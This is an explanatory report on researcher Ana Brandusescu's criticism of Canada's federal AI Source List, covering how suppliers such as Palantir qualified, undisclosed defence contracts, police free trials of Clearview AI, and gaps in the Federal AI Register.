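# Ana Brandusescu on Canadian Government AI Procurement and the AI Source List

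## Brandusescu's research and how the AI Source List works

Ana Brandusescu is a Canadian researcher who studies how governments fund, buy and oversee artificial intelligence (AI). Her best-known criticism is of the AI Source List, the federal government's list of suppliers pre-qualified to bid on government AI work. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department that runs central purchasing, opened the list in January 2019, working with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), the central agency that writes the rules for how federal departments use AI. Brandusescu objects that a company can get on the list while facing serious accusations of contributing to human rights abuses. She names Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software. Whether her objection is fair depends a good deal on what PSPC checks before it lists a supplier.

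From 2019 to 2021 Brandusescu was McConnell Professor of Practice at McGill University's Centre for Interdisciplinary Research on Montreal, where she wrote *Politique et financement de l'intelligence artificielle au Canada* (*Artificial intelligence policy and funding in Canada*, 2021). Between March and June 2020 she interviewed 53 experts based in Canada, including officials, lawyers, industry analysts, human rights advocates and academics. She compared their accounts with public records: federal grants, federal contracts, the supplier list, and a directory of more than 710 organizations in Canadian AI. She calls the research exploratory, which seems right. She did not speak only to critics, since her interviewees included two architects of the government's AI risk questionnaire and two people from MindBridge, a company on the list. Still, the interviews are much better evidence of what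 informed people thought of the rules than of how a PSPC evaluator marked any particular application.

The Centre for Interdisciplinary Research on Montreal's *Seminar* announcement lists the report's four main findings in English. Two of them are that public money for AI goes mainly to industry and to academics close to industry, and that companies linked to human rights abuses can pre-qualify as government suppliers. The Logic reported on the funding in *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group*, where Brandusescu said that "we do not have any clear regulatory frameworks".

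Brandusescu testified to Parliament in 2022. Her doctoral research is on privatization, a theme that *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI* (2025) extends to generative AI. She argues that large technology companies influence the rules whether the state or the industry itself is regulating, and that governance *of* AI is turning into governance *by* AI, with algorithms that hire, discipline and fire people. She has also studied the risk assessments that departments complete for their own systems.

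### From consultation to list

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) began by posting a request for information on June 28, 2018, to learn what products were on the market and how companies priced them, according to its *Artificial intelligence source list*. More than 130 people from industry, government and partner organizations attended an industry day on July 20, and one-on-one meetings with companies followed in September. PSPC says academia and civil society also took part in the consultation, but the only events on its timeline are the industry day and the company meetings.

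The AI Source List has three categories of work. "Insights and predictive modelling" is, roughly, software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make forecasts. "Machine interactions" would include chatbots. "Cognitive automation" is the vaguest label, and presumably covers software that does office work a person would otherwise do, such as reading and sorting applications.

PSPC then published an Invitation to Qualify (ITQ), the public notice that sets the criteria a company must meet to join the list. It had received 87 responses when the notice closed on November 5, 2018. PSPC qualified 74 of those suppliers, or 85 percent, and published the list on January 15, 2019. The totals alone don't show whether the applicants were strong or the bar was low.

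### What a supplier has to show

The ITQ has three mandatory criteria, on a supplier's past projects, staff and approach to ethics. The criterion on past projects is the clearest, because companies pressed PSPC about it and PSPC posted its answers in the 2020 version of the notice, *AI-IA Artificial Intelligence Source List*, on CanadaBuys, the government's tender site.

A supplier had to have delivered AI products, solutions or services in at least one of the three categories of work, as prime contractor or subcontractor, within the previous three years. Only completed projects counted, and the top band required at least five. For each project, the supplier had to describe the scope, complexity and results and give at least one reference.

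One company asked PSPC to compare two firms. The first had finished five one-month projects in half a year. The second had a single year-long project with four milestones, three of them complete. PSPC replied that milestones are not projects, and it did not dispute the company's assumption that five short projects would be enough. The test therefore counts finished projects, and a firm with five small ones could apparently reach the top band ahead of a firm with one very large one.

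The ethics criterion matters more for Brandusescu's argument, since Palantir qualified while that criterion applied. PSPC made one other check on a supplier's conduct by requiring each applicant to list foreign criminal charges and convictions, for itself, its affiliates and its proposed first-tier subcontractors, where these resembled offences in the government's integrity policy. The applicant only had to answer to the best of its knowledge and belief. Because the check covered only criminal charges and convictions, an applicant would not have to list an accusation from a human rights organization that never led to a charge.

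A supplier that passes goes into one of three bands, which cap the value of the work it can win. The Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* gives the limits before taxes:

- Band 1: up to $1 million
- Band 2: up to $4 million
- Band 3: up to $37.5 million

The Band 1 limit was originally $500,000, and PSPC later doubled it. A higher band includes the lower ones; the 2020 lists label the top group "Band 1, 2 and 3". Suppliers can move to a higher band. Novacene AI, an Ottawa software company, was in Band 1 in 2020, reached Band 2 before the 2020 notice ended, and is now in Band 3.

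Foreign companies can qualify. The ITQ is subject to trade agreements, including the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. In her 2021 report, Brandusescu counted about a third of the listed suppliers as headquartered abroad. She noted that the government qualifies the international company itself rather than a subsidiary incorporated in Canada.

### Growth and reissues

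The list has more than tripled since 2019. PSPC added suppliers in quarterly rounds, and Brandusescu found 89 on the list in November 2020. Updates to the CanadaBuys notice show 105 suppliers after the second-quarter round of 2021, 114 after the first-quarter round of 2022, and 121 in the last update. A later page, the Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list*, gives a total of 145.

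By October 2026 the list had 246 entries: 113 in Band 3, 68 in Band 2, 64 in Band 1, and one with no band number. The number of suppliers is probably a little lower, because "Long View" and "LongView Systems Corp.", both of Calgary and in Band 3, look like the same company. Suppliers also drop off the list. Element AI, a Montreal company, was on it in the last round of 2020 but not in the next one, after ServiceNow, another listed supplier, had agreed to buy it.

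In mid-2025, the Investigative Journalism Foundation reported that dozens of small and medium-sized businesses were still trying to get on the list. By then, Prime Minister Mark Carney had told his ministers to deploy AI "at scale".

PSPC has reissued the ITQ twice since 2020. The 2020 notice was due to close in January 2025, but PSPC replaced it early with a notice on CanadaBuys, *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List*, which had a closing date of October 8, 2024. In 2026 it issued another CanadaBuys notice under the same title, with a closing date of September 30, 2026. The 2024 and 2026 notices both say, in the same words, that PSPC wants a list of companies that have passed its mandatory criteria and can offer the government "responsible and effective" AI. The 2024 notice directs bidders to SAP Business Network, a commercial procurement platform. Neither notice's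 description lists the criteria, so readers cannot tell from them whether PSPC has changed the ethics criterion.

### One purchase, worked through

Suppose a department that issues fishing permits wants software to read applications and recommend which ones to approve. Officials expect to pay about $3 million.

Departments first decide whether to use the list, which Brandusescu points out is optional. They could instead use another supply arrangement, which is a standing agreement with pre-qualified suppliers under which departments later award individual contracts. CanadaBuys' *TBIPS AI Support Services*, a tender closing in August 2026, appears to be an example. TBIPS (Task-Based Informatics Professional Services) is the arrangement through which departments hire information technology specialists by the task.

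If the officials choose the AI Source List, PSPC's early guidance is to send their requirement to its AI procurement team, which tells them how to proceed. The work probably counts as cognitive automation. At $3 million it is too large for Band 1, so the competition is open to suppliers in Bands 2 and 3, who account for 181 of the entries on the October 2026 list.

It is less clear how many of those would get to bid. In 2020 PSPC wrote that it would invite qualified suppliers to compete for any requirement within the list's scope and value. The later Government of Canada page mentions, without explaining it, "an innovative method to select eligible vendors to submit bids", which suggests a shorter list of bidders. Departments can also host webinars to answer suppliers' questions during the solicitation.

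A place on the list gives a company the right to compete under this procedure but doesn't guarantee work, so a company could stay on the list for years without getting a federal AI contract. This affects how to read Brandusescu's criticism, because Palantir's listing is evidence that PSPC found it eligible but not, by itself, that any department bought anything from it.

PSPC issued the first solicitation under the AI Source List on February 28, 2019, for a platform that the Canada School of Public Service could use to evaluate regulations. The first contract under the list followed in July. The government names nine departments and agencies that have bought through the list, including Health Canada, Transport Canada and the immigration department.

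### The Directive and the Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The permit software would also come under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, whether or not the supplier is on the list. The directive is the set of Treasury Board rules that departments must follow when software makes or supports administrative decisions. It covers systems that departments built or bought after April 1, 2020.

Under the Directive, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a questionnaire that scores the system's risk, before it puts the system into production. When Brandusescu described the AIA in 2021, it had 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, covering areas such as the business process, the data and the system's design. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no effect on people) to Level IV (very serious and irreversible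 effects). Outside experts must review the system from Level II upward, and a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. If the permit software were rated Level III, it could recommend refusing an application, but an official would have to make the decision.

National security systems fall outside the Directive. A department that bought similar software for such a system would owe no AIA under it.

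Michael Karlin, one of the AIA's architects, told Brandusescu that publishing the results would probably be enough to convince departments not to cut corners. Petra Molnar, a researcher at York University, was more doubtful. She asked what the AIA could achieve without a meaningful way to hold anyone to account or obtain redress. The AIA is also limited to one system and a department's use of it. It does not vet the company that built the system, and PSPC has already qualified that company by the time a department fills in the form.

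The only formal link between the list and the questionnaire is the AIA commitment, a voluntary statement that a listed supplier can send to TBS. Brandusescu's report treats it as signing up to the AIA itself, and describes the questions as meant for companies that design AI systems. But the supplier commits only to "seeking confirmation from our Government of Canada clients of their AIA results", so the results belong to the department and the supplier only has to ask for them. According to the Government of Canada, the commitment is not legally binding and does not affect a supplier's place on the list or the award of later contracts.

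Even so, most suppliers have not made it. In November 2020, 45 of the 89 suppliers (51 percent) had. In October 2026, 68 of 246 entries (28 percent) had, including Palantir.

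## How Palantir qualified and why Brandusescu wants it removed

Palantir was one of the 74 suppliers on the first AI Source List in January 2019. In *Ottawa’s AI ethics test didn’t consider Palantir’s controversial work*, Murad Hemmadi (2019) reconstructed how the company qualified from a partly redacted copy of its application, which The Logic obtained through an access-to-information request.

Palantir's application was 52 pages of case studies, résumés and business principles. It apparently did not mention the company's contracts with American police forces or with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), though the redactions leave a little room for doubt. ICE is the US agency that detains and deports migrants. Daniel Munro, a senior fellow at the University of Toronto's Munk School who read the documents for The Logic, called the omission "a huge elephant in the room".

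Palantir's critics had two main complaints at the time. The Los Angeles police used its software to pick out people they thought likely to break the law. A civil rights group said the program had created a "racist feedback loop". The police ended the program in 2019. In May 2019, Mijente, a Latino advocacy organization, released documents that it said showed ICE using Palantir's software in a 2017 operation. In that operation, agents arrested 443 people by targeting relatives of children who crossed the Mexican border alone. Palantir denies that its technology is used in this way.

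Mijente's documents came out four months after PSPC published the list, so evaluators could not have considered them in the original screening. But officials evidently knew of Palantir's reputation. A person with knowledge of the process told Hemmadi that the company's history was a "big point of discussion".

### The submission-only rule

Officials could discuss that history but could not use it in their evaluation, because federal procurement rules require them to judge a company only on its submission. The rules are meant to prevent any bidder from gaining or losing because of outside information that may not apply to the work.

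There is a decent case for this rule. Palantir disputes Mijente's account, so an evaluator who marked the company down for it would have been judging a contested accusation from press coverage, without hearing the company's answer. If outside information counted, rival bidders would also have a reason to supply it.

Letting applicants choose the evidence is a problem. In the Invitation to Qualify (ITQ), the government asked companies for examples of how they handled ethics when delivering AI, such as testing for bias and collecting data fairly and inclusively. A company could answer in full without naming its most criticized client.

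Palantir gave a fairly detailed answer. It described the social implications of its work as "a first-order concern", and said that a team of privacy and civil liberties experts reported to its chief executive, Alex Karp, and worked with its engineers on product design. It also listed the principles it uses to evaluate possible projects, which include looking for bias in training data, judging whether results might be unfair to vulnerable groups, and considering whether a project should use AI at all.

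The officials checked whether a company had adequately answered the question but did not test its claims. If a company showed that it had set up an ethics committee, for instance, they did not assess whether the committee was any good. Palantir therefore passed the ethics criterion by describing its ethics well enough. We can infer very little from that about how it applied its principles to a client like ICE, which is what Brandusescu cares about.

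Munro did not think the submission was necessarily misleading, but he wanted Palantir to acknowledge the hard cases and explain why it had taken them on. He also partly blamed the government's criteria, which covered how well the technology worked and how to reduce bias but did not require companies to justify using AI on a given project. If he is right, lifting the submission-only rule would not have been enough, because officials would still have needed a criterion that Palantir's work for ICE failed.

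PSPC spokesperson Stéfanie Hamel replied that the department had evaluated each proposal against the criteria in the ITQ, that a place on the list guaranteed no work, and that each later purchase would have its own requirements and evaluation criteria. A department can therefore set stricter criteria when it buys something. PSPC did not say whether it had known about Palantir's work for US law enforcement, and it declined to release the scorecard.

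Five months earlier, in June 2019, Hamel had given a different account to Hemmadi (2019) for *Controversial data-mining firm Palantir signs million-dollar deal with defence department*. She said that the government had considered Palantir's work with US security agencies, among other factors, when it pre-qualified the company. The two accounts could both be true if the case studies covered some security work, such as work for the US military, but left out ICE and the police. Otherwise the June statement was wrong. The November account deserves more weight because it is based on the application itself, but the scorecard would be better evidence than either.

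### Brandusescu's case for removal

In 2021, Brandusescu found that companies linked to human rights abuses can pre-qualify, relying for Palantir on a 2020 Amnesty International briefing. Amnesty argued that by supplying ICE, the company ran a high risk of contributing to abuses of migrants and asylum seekers. The briefing appeared more than a year after Palantir joined the list, so it cannot show that PSPC ignored evidence in 2018. It better supports the narrower complaint that PSPC kept the company on the list once the evidence was public.

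She made that complaint to the House of Commons ethics committee in 2022, during its study of facial recognition. In her opening statement, published in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, she proposed removing companies linked to human rights abuses, "like Palantir", from the list. Later in the hearing, the New Democrat MP Matthew Green asked how to bring human rights into procurement. She answered that the government now knew Palantir "has caused human rights abuses or is linked to them", and called taking it off the list "one simple step".

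That phrase contains two different claims. To say that Palantir caused abuses, she would need to show what its software did in particular operations, which the company disputes. The claim that it is linked to them is much easier to support, since nobody denies that Palantir works for ICE. But "linked" is a loose standard for excluding a supplier. Amazon, Microsoft and the big consulting firms are also on the list, and a determined critic could probably link several of them to abuses.

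Palantir's work for the US immigration authorities has grown considerably since Brandusescu testified. The company has signed more than $81 million in contracts with ICE since January 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Spent $46.8 Million on Secret Palantir Contract for Special Forces*. One contract, worth $30 million, is for ImmigrationOS, a platform that combines federal databases to track undocumented immigrants. Fortune (2025) reported another contract with US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the agency that handles green cards, and described a growing backlash against the company's ICE work. These contracts don't prove abuse, but they do make the relationship she objected to more central to immigration enforcement.

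### Was the definition of AI to blame?

At the same hearing, Bloc Québécois MP René Villemure asked Brandusescu about Palantir. She said that Palantir is a data analytics company and that the Treasury Board defines artificial intelligence very broadly, as information technology that does tasks which would ordinarily take "biological brain power". "This is how Palantir managed to be on this list", she concluded, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

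She is right that the list includes a very wide range of companies. MasterCard is on it under financial services, and Learning Tree under training. A narrow definition might have excluded Palantir, whose main product joins up other people's databases.

Still, the definition explains only why Palantir could apply. Officials who were discussing the company's history gave that history no weight because of the submission-only rule. Even if the Treasury Board had used a much stricter definition, Clearview AI, the facial recognition company that Brandusescu criticized in the same testimony, could still have qualified, because it would meet almost any definition of AI. And if a strict definition had excluded Palantir, it would have done so because of the kind of software the company sells, without regard to human rights.

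The documents therefore better support the explanation that Palantir qualified because of the submission-only rule and an ethics question that did not cover clients. PSPC could address this while keeping the rule by asking applicants to disclose and explain their most contested work, much as it already asks them about foreign criminal charges.

In another answer, Brandusescu told the committee that the Treasury Board and the privacy commissioner always turn up in these discussions but "I never see the procurement people". That came closer to the real cause, because PSPC's procurement staff ran the screening.

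### The AIA commitment

Palantir had made the voluntary AIA commitment by November 2020, but Element AI, then one of Canada's best-known AI companies, had not. Anyone who took the commitment as a sign of good conduct would have ranked Palantir above Element AI.

When Palantir answered "yes", it promised only to ask its federal clients for their AIA results, so that it could apply "appropriate mitigation strategies" to the project. Nobody assessed the company itself. In 2022 Brandusescu was still asking the committee to think about "who can commit to the AIA", as though suppliers signed up to the assessment. On that reading, Palantir's "yes" is rather alarming, because it suggests that a company accused of abuses has passed an ethics check or promised to take one.

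The commitment could still be useful. A company that learned its client's system had scored Level III could design the software around the need for a human decision. But Palantir's known federal customer is National Defence. Because of the Directive's national security exemption, there would probably be no assessment to ask for on special forces software, in which case Palantir could keep its commitment without doing anything.

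The "yes" entries on the current list are no more informative. Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have made the commitment, while Cohere, Google Cloud and KPMG are listed as "not yet".

### Palantir's federal contracts

The first federal contract with Palantir that the government disclosed dates from March 28, 2019, ten weeks after PSPC published the list. The Canadian Special Operations Forces Command, which includes the counter-terrorism unit Joint Task Force 2, paid $997,434 for a one-year licence to evaluate Gotham, Palantir's software for combining large data sets, finding connections in them and tracking individuals. Two years earlier, the defence department and Public Safety Canada had told the CBC that they had never bought or used the company's technology.

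PSPC awarded the contract on Defence's behalf, without competition. The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* lists "Exclusive Rights" as the reason and includes a note that the contract was missing from an earlier public disclosure. Defence told Hemmadi that few companies in the world had developed this type of software. The contract did not come through the AI Source List, which had not yet produced any contracts.

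A much larger contract, again for Gotham for special forces, followed on March 27, 2020, with an initial value of about $14.4 million. The Deep Dive, drawing on records obtained by the Investigative Journalism Foundation (IJF), reports that Defence awarded this one without competition too, on the grounds that Palantir was the "only supplier that could meet the key requirement". The department then amended the contract 12 times to pay for more software support, staff travel and additional military users. The March 2025 amendment added $5.8 million, bringing the total to $44.4 million.

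Defence told the IJF that it had spent $46.8 million, which is $2.4 million more than the contract's amended value. The spending figure may include taxes or the 2019 pilot. Both amounts exceed the AI Source List's $37.5 million ceiling.

The public learned of this contract five and a half years late. *The Defence Department had a $14M contract with Palantir* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported it in September 2025, after the government tabled documents in response to an MP's question. A Defence spokesperson blamed the delay on an error on the federal contracts website. The IJF later found that the contract had been identified as "not for public disclosure", according to *Feds signed $5.4 billion in secret procurement contracts last year* (Clarke, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's explanation, because a website fault would not produce that label. Another Defence spokesperson, asked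 why the contract had stayed secret, cited national security and declined to explain. The 2025 disclosure was also out of date, since it gave the original value of $14.4 million when the contract was already worth about three times that.

In the Senate on June 9, 2026, Yonah Martin asked about the missing $30 million. The government's representative, Pierre Moreau, replied that the contract had gone to a Canadian branch of Palantir after an "open and competitive bidding process", according to the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026). His answer conflicts with the records of the 2020 contract. He may have had another Palantir contract in mind, but Martin was clearly describing the special forces contract.

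By then a smaller purchase had come out, a $3.7 million contract that Defence signed with Palantir in June 2025 for a "data integration and analytics platform subscription". The Peak reported that it surfaced only because a Conservative MP had asked about federal AI contracts. In July 2026 Vescera and Clarke (2026), in *Defence department to buy Palantir software for $7.4 million each year*, reported another deal, which the government said it had "inadvertently omitted" to announce. Any one of these lapses could be an honest mistake, but together they make it hard to treat a lack of published contracts as evidence that a department isn't using Palantir.

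Much of the political criticism in 2026 was about data sovereignty, meaning Canadian control over Canadian data, more than about migrants. Vescera (2026) reported in *NDP’s Lewis slams secret federal contract with Palantir* that the New Democrats' leader, Avi Lewis, said the special forces contract could threaten the prime minister's plans for data sovereignty, and that Palantir called his comments "inaccurate and baseless".

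### What removal would change

Palantir was still on the AI Source List in October 2026, in Band 3. Its entry lists its headquarters as Palo Alto, but Hemmadi placed them in Denver by 2025, so PSPC may not have checked the entry closely for some years.

Removing Palantir from the list would not have prevented either special forces contract, because Defence awarded both without competition. Those two contracts account for nearly all known spending on Palantir up to mid-2026.

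The $3.7 million purchase is less certain. A copy of a Toronto Star report by Alex Ballingall, posted on a web forum, describes it as a "call up" on an existing supply arrangement with Palantir, without naming the arrangement. Palantir has at least two that could fit:

- CanadaBuys' *Accelerating Backlog Resolution with Intelligent Automation and Augmentation* covers data analysis software and runs from November 2023 to November 2028. PSPC awarded it by competition among suppliers already qualified under another arrangement.
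- CanadaBuys' *TBIPS SA* covers information technology services and runs from January 2024 to July 2028. PSPC set it up under a different solicitation from the AI Source List.

The 2023 arrangement looks like the better match, because Defence bought a software subscription. It may be connected to the AI Source List, since the same PSPC official is the contact for both, but there is no mention of the list in its notice. Both are listed at zero value, which is normal for a supply arrangement.

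If PSPC removed Palantir from the AI Source List, the company could no longer compete for work through the list, but it would formally keep two other supply arrangements until 2028, and Defence could still buy from it without competition. The list names the American parent, Palantir Technologies Inc., while the 2019 and 2020 contracts and both supply arrangements are with its subsidiary, Palantir Technologies Canada Inc.

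Some of Palantir's software may reach the Canadian military without any Canadian purchase. The Deep Dive reports that Defence withheld information from Parliament about Palantir's use at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, because it was "proprietary to the United States Government". Brandusescu told the committee about a comparable case, in which Clearview AI offered police free trials, so there was never a contract to screen.

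She has a stronger argument based on what the government has told departments about the list. Jane Philpott, then minister of digital government, said in March 2019 that the list would give them access to "world-renowned companies that they can trust". PSPC had checked that these companies could describe their ethics adequately, which is a poor basis for telling anyone to trust them. Removing Palantir would withdraw that endorsement from one company, but the other suppliers would keep it based on similarly untested answers.

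## What public records show and omit about federal AI purchases

Since 2004, the federal government has published its contracts worth more than $10,000. Brandusescu used these records to try to add up federal AI spending for her 2021 report. She got two totals, $15 million and $26.5 billion, but neither measures what the government spent on AI.

### Two ways to count

Brandusescu got the smaller figure by searching the government's contracts database for five English terms: "artificial intelligence", "AI", "ADM" (automated decision-making), "machine learning" and "deep learning". She found 93 contracts, awarded between March 2006 and June 2020 and worth an average of about $160,000.

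A keyword search like this depends on the words officials chose when they recorded the contract. Defence filed its first Palantir contract under information technology and telecommunications consultants, although the AI Source List lists the company under general AI solutions. Brandusescu could find the contract only by searching for Palantir by name. Her keywords found only 14 of the listed suppliers and missed IBM and Microsoft. Two of the 14, Chillwall AI and Element AI, have "AI" in their names, which may be why they came up.

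The search results may also have included matches unrelated to AI, unless she removed them by hand, because "ADM" is the usual federal abbreviation for assistant deputy minister.

To get the larger figure, $26.5 billion, she added up every federal contract that companies on the AI Source List had held since 2002. She found contracts for 63 of them. The biggest recipients were IBM Canada, Calian, Microsoft Canada, Thales Canada and CGI. IBM had received $2.3 billion, more than 150 times her keyword total. But this method counts everything a company sold to the government, including work it did long before the list existed. Most of the money presumably paid for ordinary computing, consulting and defence equipment.

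The true figure is almost certainly between the two, but the range is too wide to be very useful. To narrow it, someone would have to read the contracts and decide which involved AI, and even then they could easily miss software in which AI is only one of many features.

She searched federal grants and contributions using the same keywords and found 1,322 of them, worth $1.1 billion. That is more than 70 times the value of the AI purchases she found, but the ratio is not a reliable measure of how much Ottawa spends on subsidizing AI compared with buying it. A company describing a research project for a grant has good reason to mention AI, while an official recording a software licence does not.

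### Where a supplier comes from

Brandusescu counts about a third of the suppliers on the list as foreign, but their share of the money could be quite different. The five biggest recipients in her supplier data include IBM Canada, Microsoft Canada and Thales Canada, all subsidiaries of foreign companies.

Official records can also make a foreign supplier look local. Collins (2026), in *Disguise Canadian?*, examined what PSPC told Parliament about Procura, a chatbot that helps suppliers find general information about federal procurement. Conservative MP Kurt Holman had asked for details of each contract, including where the vendor was "headquartered or primarily located", and PSPC answered that all three vendors were in Ottawa.

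Teksystems, which won three contracts worth $609,761, and Infosys Public Services, which won one worth $145,218, both have their headquarters in Maryland. Infosys Public Services has an Indian parent company. The third vendor, the accounting firm PwC, won a contract for $248,529. PSPC told Collins that Teksystems and Infosys have registered business addresses in Ottawa and that PwC's is in Toronto. It did not explain why it had listed PwC as Ottawa-based.

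PwC is an awkward example because its national firms are separate partnerships and its global network is based in London. But Holman clearly wasn't asking for a registered address. The answer also matters more than it would have a few years ago, because the government's Buy Canadian Policy took effect in December 2025.

Nobody outside government knew what Procura had cost until PSPC answered Holman's question. Collins puts the total at $1.2 million, though the contract values she lists add up to about $1.0 million. Palantir's special forces contract also became public through an MP's question.

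### Clearview AI and free trials

A contracts database cannot include software that a company gives away. Clearview AI, an American company, copied more than three billion photographs from websites and sold police a tool for matching faces against them. In *Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement* (2021), legal and policy researcher Yuan Stevens and Brandusescu report that more than 30 Canadian police departments had used free trials by the time the public heard of the company in January 2020. Officers had run about 3,400 searches from 150 accounts.

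The company promoted its software at conferences on child exploitation, where it offered police free trials of 30 to 60 days. Officers could start using it without a tender or a purchase order, and so without creating any of the procurement documents that governments publish. Stevens and Brandusescu concluded that free trials "essentially override the procurement process".

They identified two other gaps. Disclosure rules vary between jurisdictions, and half of the police agencies that tried Clearview were in Ontario, which had no open registry of public purchases. Cheap software can also fall below disclosure thresholds. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, had a contract with Clearview for $5,000, half the amount that would have triggered federal disclosure.

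Brandusescu overstated the case in 2022, when she told the House of Commons ethics committee that there was "never a contract or procurement process involved". That was true of nearly every police force but not of the RCMP, as she had pointed out in her own essay a year earlier. A rule on free trials would therefore not have exposed the RCMP's paid licences. To expose those, the government would have had to lower the $10,000 threshold or drop it for this kind of software.

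The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the findings of its investigation into the RCMP in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021). The RCMP had bought two Clearview licences in October 2019, and its members had also used free trials. Clearview's records showed hundreds of searches from at least 19 RCMP accounts, so most of the accounts were probably trials.

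The commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act. Clearview had collected the photographs unlawfully, and in the commissioner's view a federal institution may not collect personal information from a company that obtained it that way. The RCMP argued that the Act does not expressly require it to check whether its private partners obeyed the law, and that such a duty would be unreasonable, but it agreed to carry out the commissioner's recommendations.

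The RCMP at first told the commissioner, wrongly, that it was not using Clearview, which is the more worrying finding for anyone designing a registry. It later said that it had used the software in a limited way, mainly to identify and rescue child victims of online sexual abuse, but it could not satisfactorily account for the vast majority of its searches. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the force had no system for tracking new ways of collecting personal information, and an institution cannot report tools it doesn't know its officers have signed up for. The RCMP has since set up a unit to review new investigative technology, a step that is probably necessary before any useful disclosure of trials.

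### The two registries she asked for

In her 2022 testimony, published by openparliament.ca, Brandusescu proposed two public registries. The first would list free software trials across the federal government, including law enforcement, under a disclosure policy written by the privacy commissioner. The second, created jointly by the commissioner and the Treasury Board, would list AI systems. She especially wanted it to cover law enforcement, national security and any agency considering facial identification for benefits such as employment insurance.

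Brandusescu argued that researchers and journalists could use an AI registry to inform the public. She said that at the time they still had to file access-to-information requests to learn what AI the government was using.

A federal registry of trials would have missed most of the Clearview affair because nearly all the police forces involved were municipal or provincial. The registry would have covered the RCMP, but the RCMP did not know what it would have had to report.

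The House of Commons ethics committee (ETHI), which heard from her, adopted both ideas in its 2022 recommendations. It called on the government to make institutions disclose any algorithmic tool they acquire, including through free trials, and to create a public AI registry. The committee's registry was far more ambitious than hers in one respect, because it would have listed tools used by "any entity operating in Canada", including private companies.

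But the committee made both recommendations "subject to national security concerns", and national security was one of the areas Brandusescu most wanted the registry to cover. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies surveillance, objected to this condition in *A Good Start*.

### What the Federal AI Register records

The government published the first version of its Federal AI Register on November 28, 2025. It covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research projects to tools in everyday use, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The Secretariat left out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers and virtual assistants.

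Each entry in the federal AI register has 23 data fields, many of which give the same information in French and English. *Canada's proposed AI Register*, by the law professor Teresa Scassa, explains that the fields include the system's purpose, main users, status, data sources, developer, and whether it uses personal information. Entries for systems that a department bought also name the vendor. The register has no field for the cost, the contract number or how the department chose the supplier.

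In the earlier example of the $3 million fishing-permit software, a reader could learn from the Register what the software does and who made it, and could look for the price in the contracts database, where the purchase might be listed only as "software licences". Only the supplier's name would link the two entries. That might be enough to match them if the supplier were a small company with one federal contract, but not if it were Microsoft, which has many.

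Free trials are also hard to identify. The Register includes pilots, such as tests of the legal research tools Westlaw Edge and Lexis+ AI, but it has no field showing whether a pilot was paid or free. The Register therefore partly meets Brandusescu's second request and barely meets her first.

### The 2026 study of the Register

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They first counted what was in the structured fields, such as developer, vendor and status. One author then coded the written descriptions using a framework covering human discretion, bureaucratic process and the algorithm itself. The four authors settled disagreements through discussion.

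Departments built 43.3 percent of the systems in-house, outside vendors built 38.1 percent, and 6.1 percent were open source. Microsoft was the vendor for 46 systems, or roughly three in ten of those built by vendors. These are counts of systems, so we can't work out Microsoft's share of the money from them. The in-house figure may also include some purchases, because a department could presumably count a chatbot it built around a commercial language model as its own work.

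Most of the systems (86.3 percent) are for government employees, but an internal tool can still affect the public. Border agency staff, for example, use a name-matching tool called SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, and Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers interpret the flags. Nearly a quarter of all entries do not specify the system's data practices, and few mention a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

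The authors also looked for systems that should be in the Register. Chinook, which the immigration department uses in processing applications for visas and for study and work permits, does not appear under that name, though they acknowledge it may be listed under another. Only 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies are in the Register, but some of the others may have no AI to report.

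Gotham, Palantir's software for special forces, seems to be another gap. The study gives National Defence as an example of an organization that develops its registered systems exclusively in-house. If that is right, the department's entries do not list Gotham as a Palantir product, even though Defence has been paying for it since 2019.

Das and colleagues conclude that the Register offers visibility but no way for people to contest decisions. That conclusion is partly interpretive. They studied how departments describe their systems, not how the systems work, and did not calculate how consistently different coders would label the same entry. Their counts are more reliable than their interpretation, and are enough to show that a reader cannot trace a purchase through the Register.

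The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat presented this version as a starting point and took comments on it until March 31, 2026. A second version was in draft by June and due by the end of the year, according to the Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The Secretariat has committed to adding information on subjects such as training data, bias, quality assurance and privacy, but its list does not include costs or contracts.

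### Reasons for withholding information

National security is the reason the government gives most often for secrecy. Defence gave this reason for keeping the special forces contract secret, and Stevens and Brandusescu note that some RCMP contracts are withheld on the same grounds. Security bodies may also not have to take part in the Register, which is part of the federal AI strategy. Organizations under the national security exemption are only "encouraged to comply", according to a copy of the strategy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models.

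Scassa accepts that publishing the tools a government uses against cyberattacks may be against the public interest. She is less willing to exempt the police, and points out that the Dutch government's register has 13 policing entries, including ones for facial recognition and predictive policing.

Trade secrets are the other common reason for withholding information. Brandusescu told the committee that she did not want law enforcement and security agencies to use them as an excuse. But she doesn't reject commercial confidentiality altogether. In 2021 she told The Logic that AI companies with significant public funding should publish annual reports or quarterly budgets "while respecting trade secrets", in the newspaper's words.

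Neither reason explains why the Register has no field for contract numbers. The government already publishes the supplier and value of most contracts over $10,000, so it could add those contracts' numbers to the Register without revealing anything new. It could leave the field blank for contracts it lawfully keeps secret, and readers would at least know that information is missing.

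## Her proposals for accountability and human rights in purchasing

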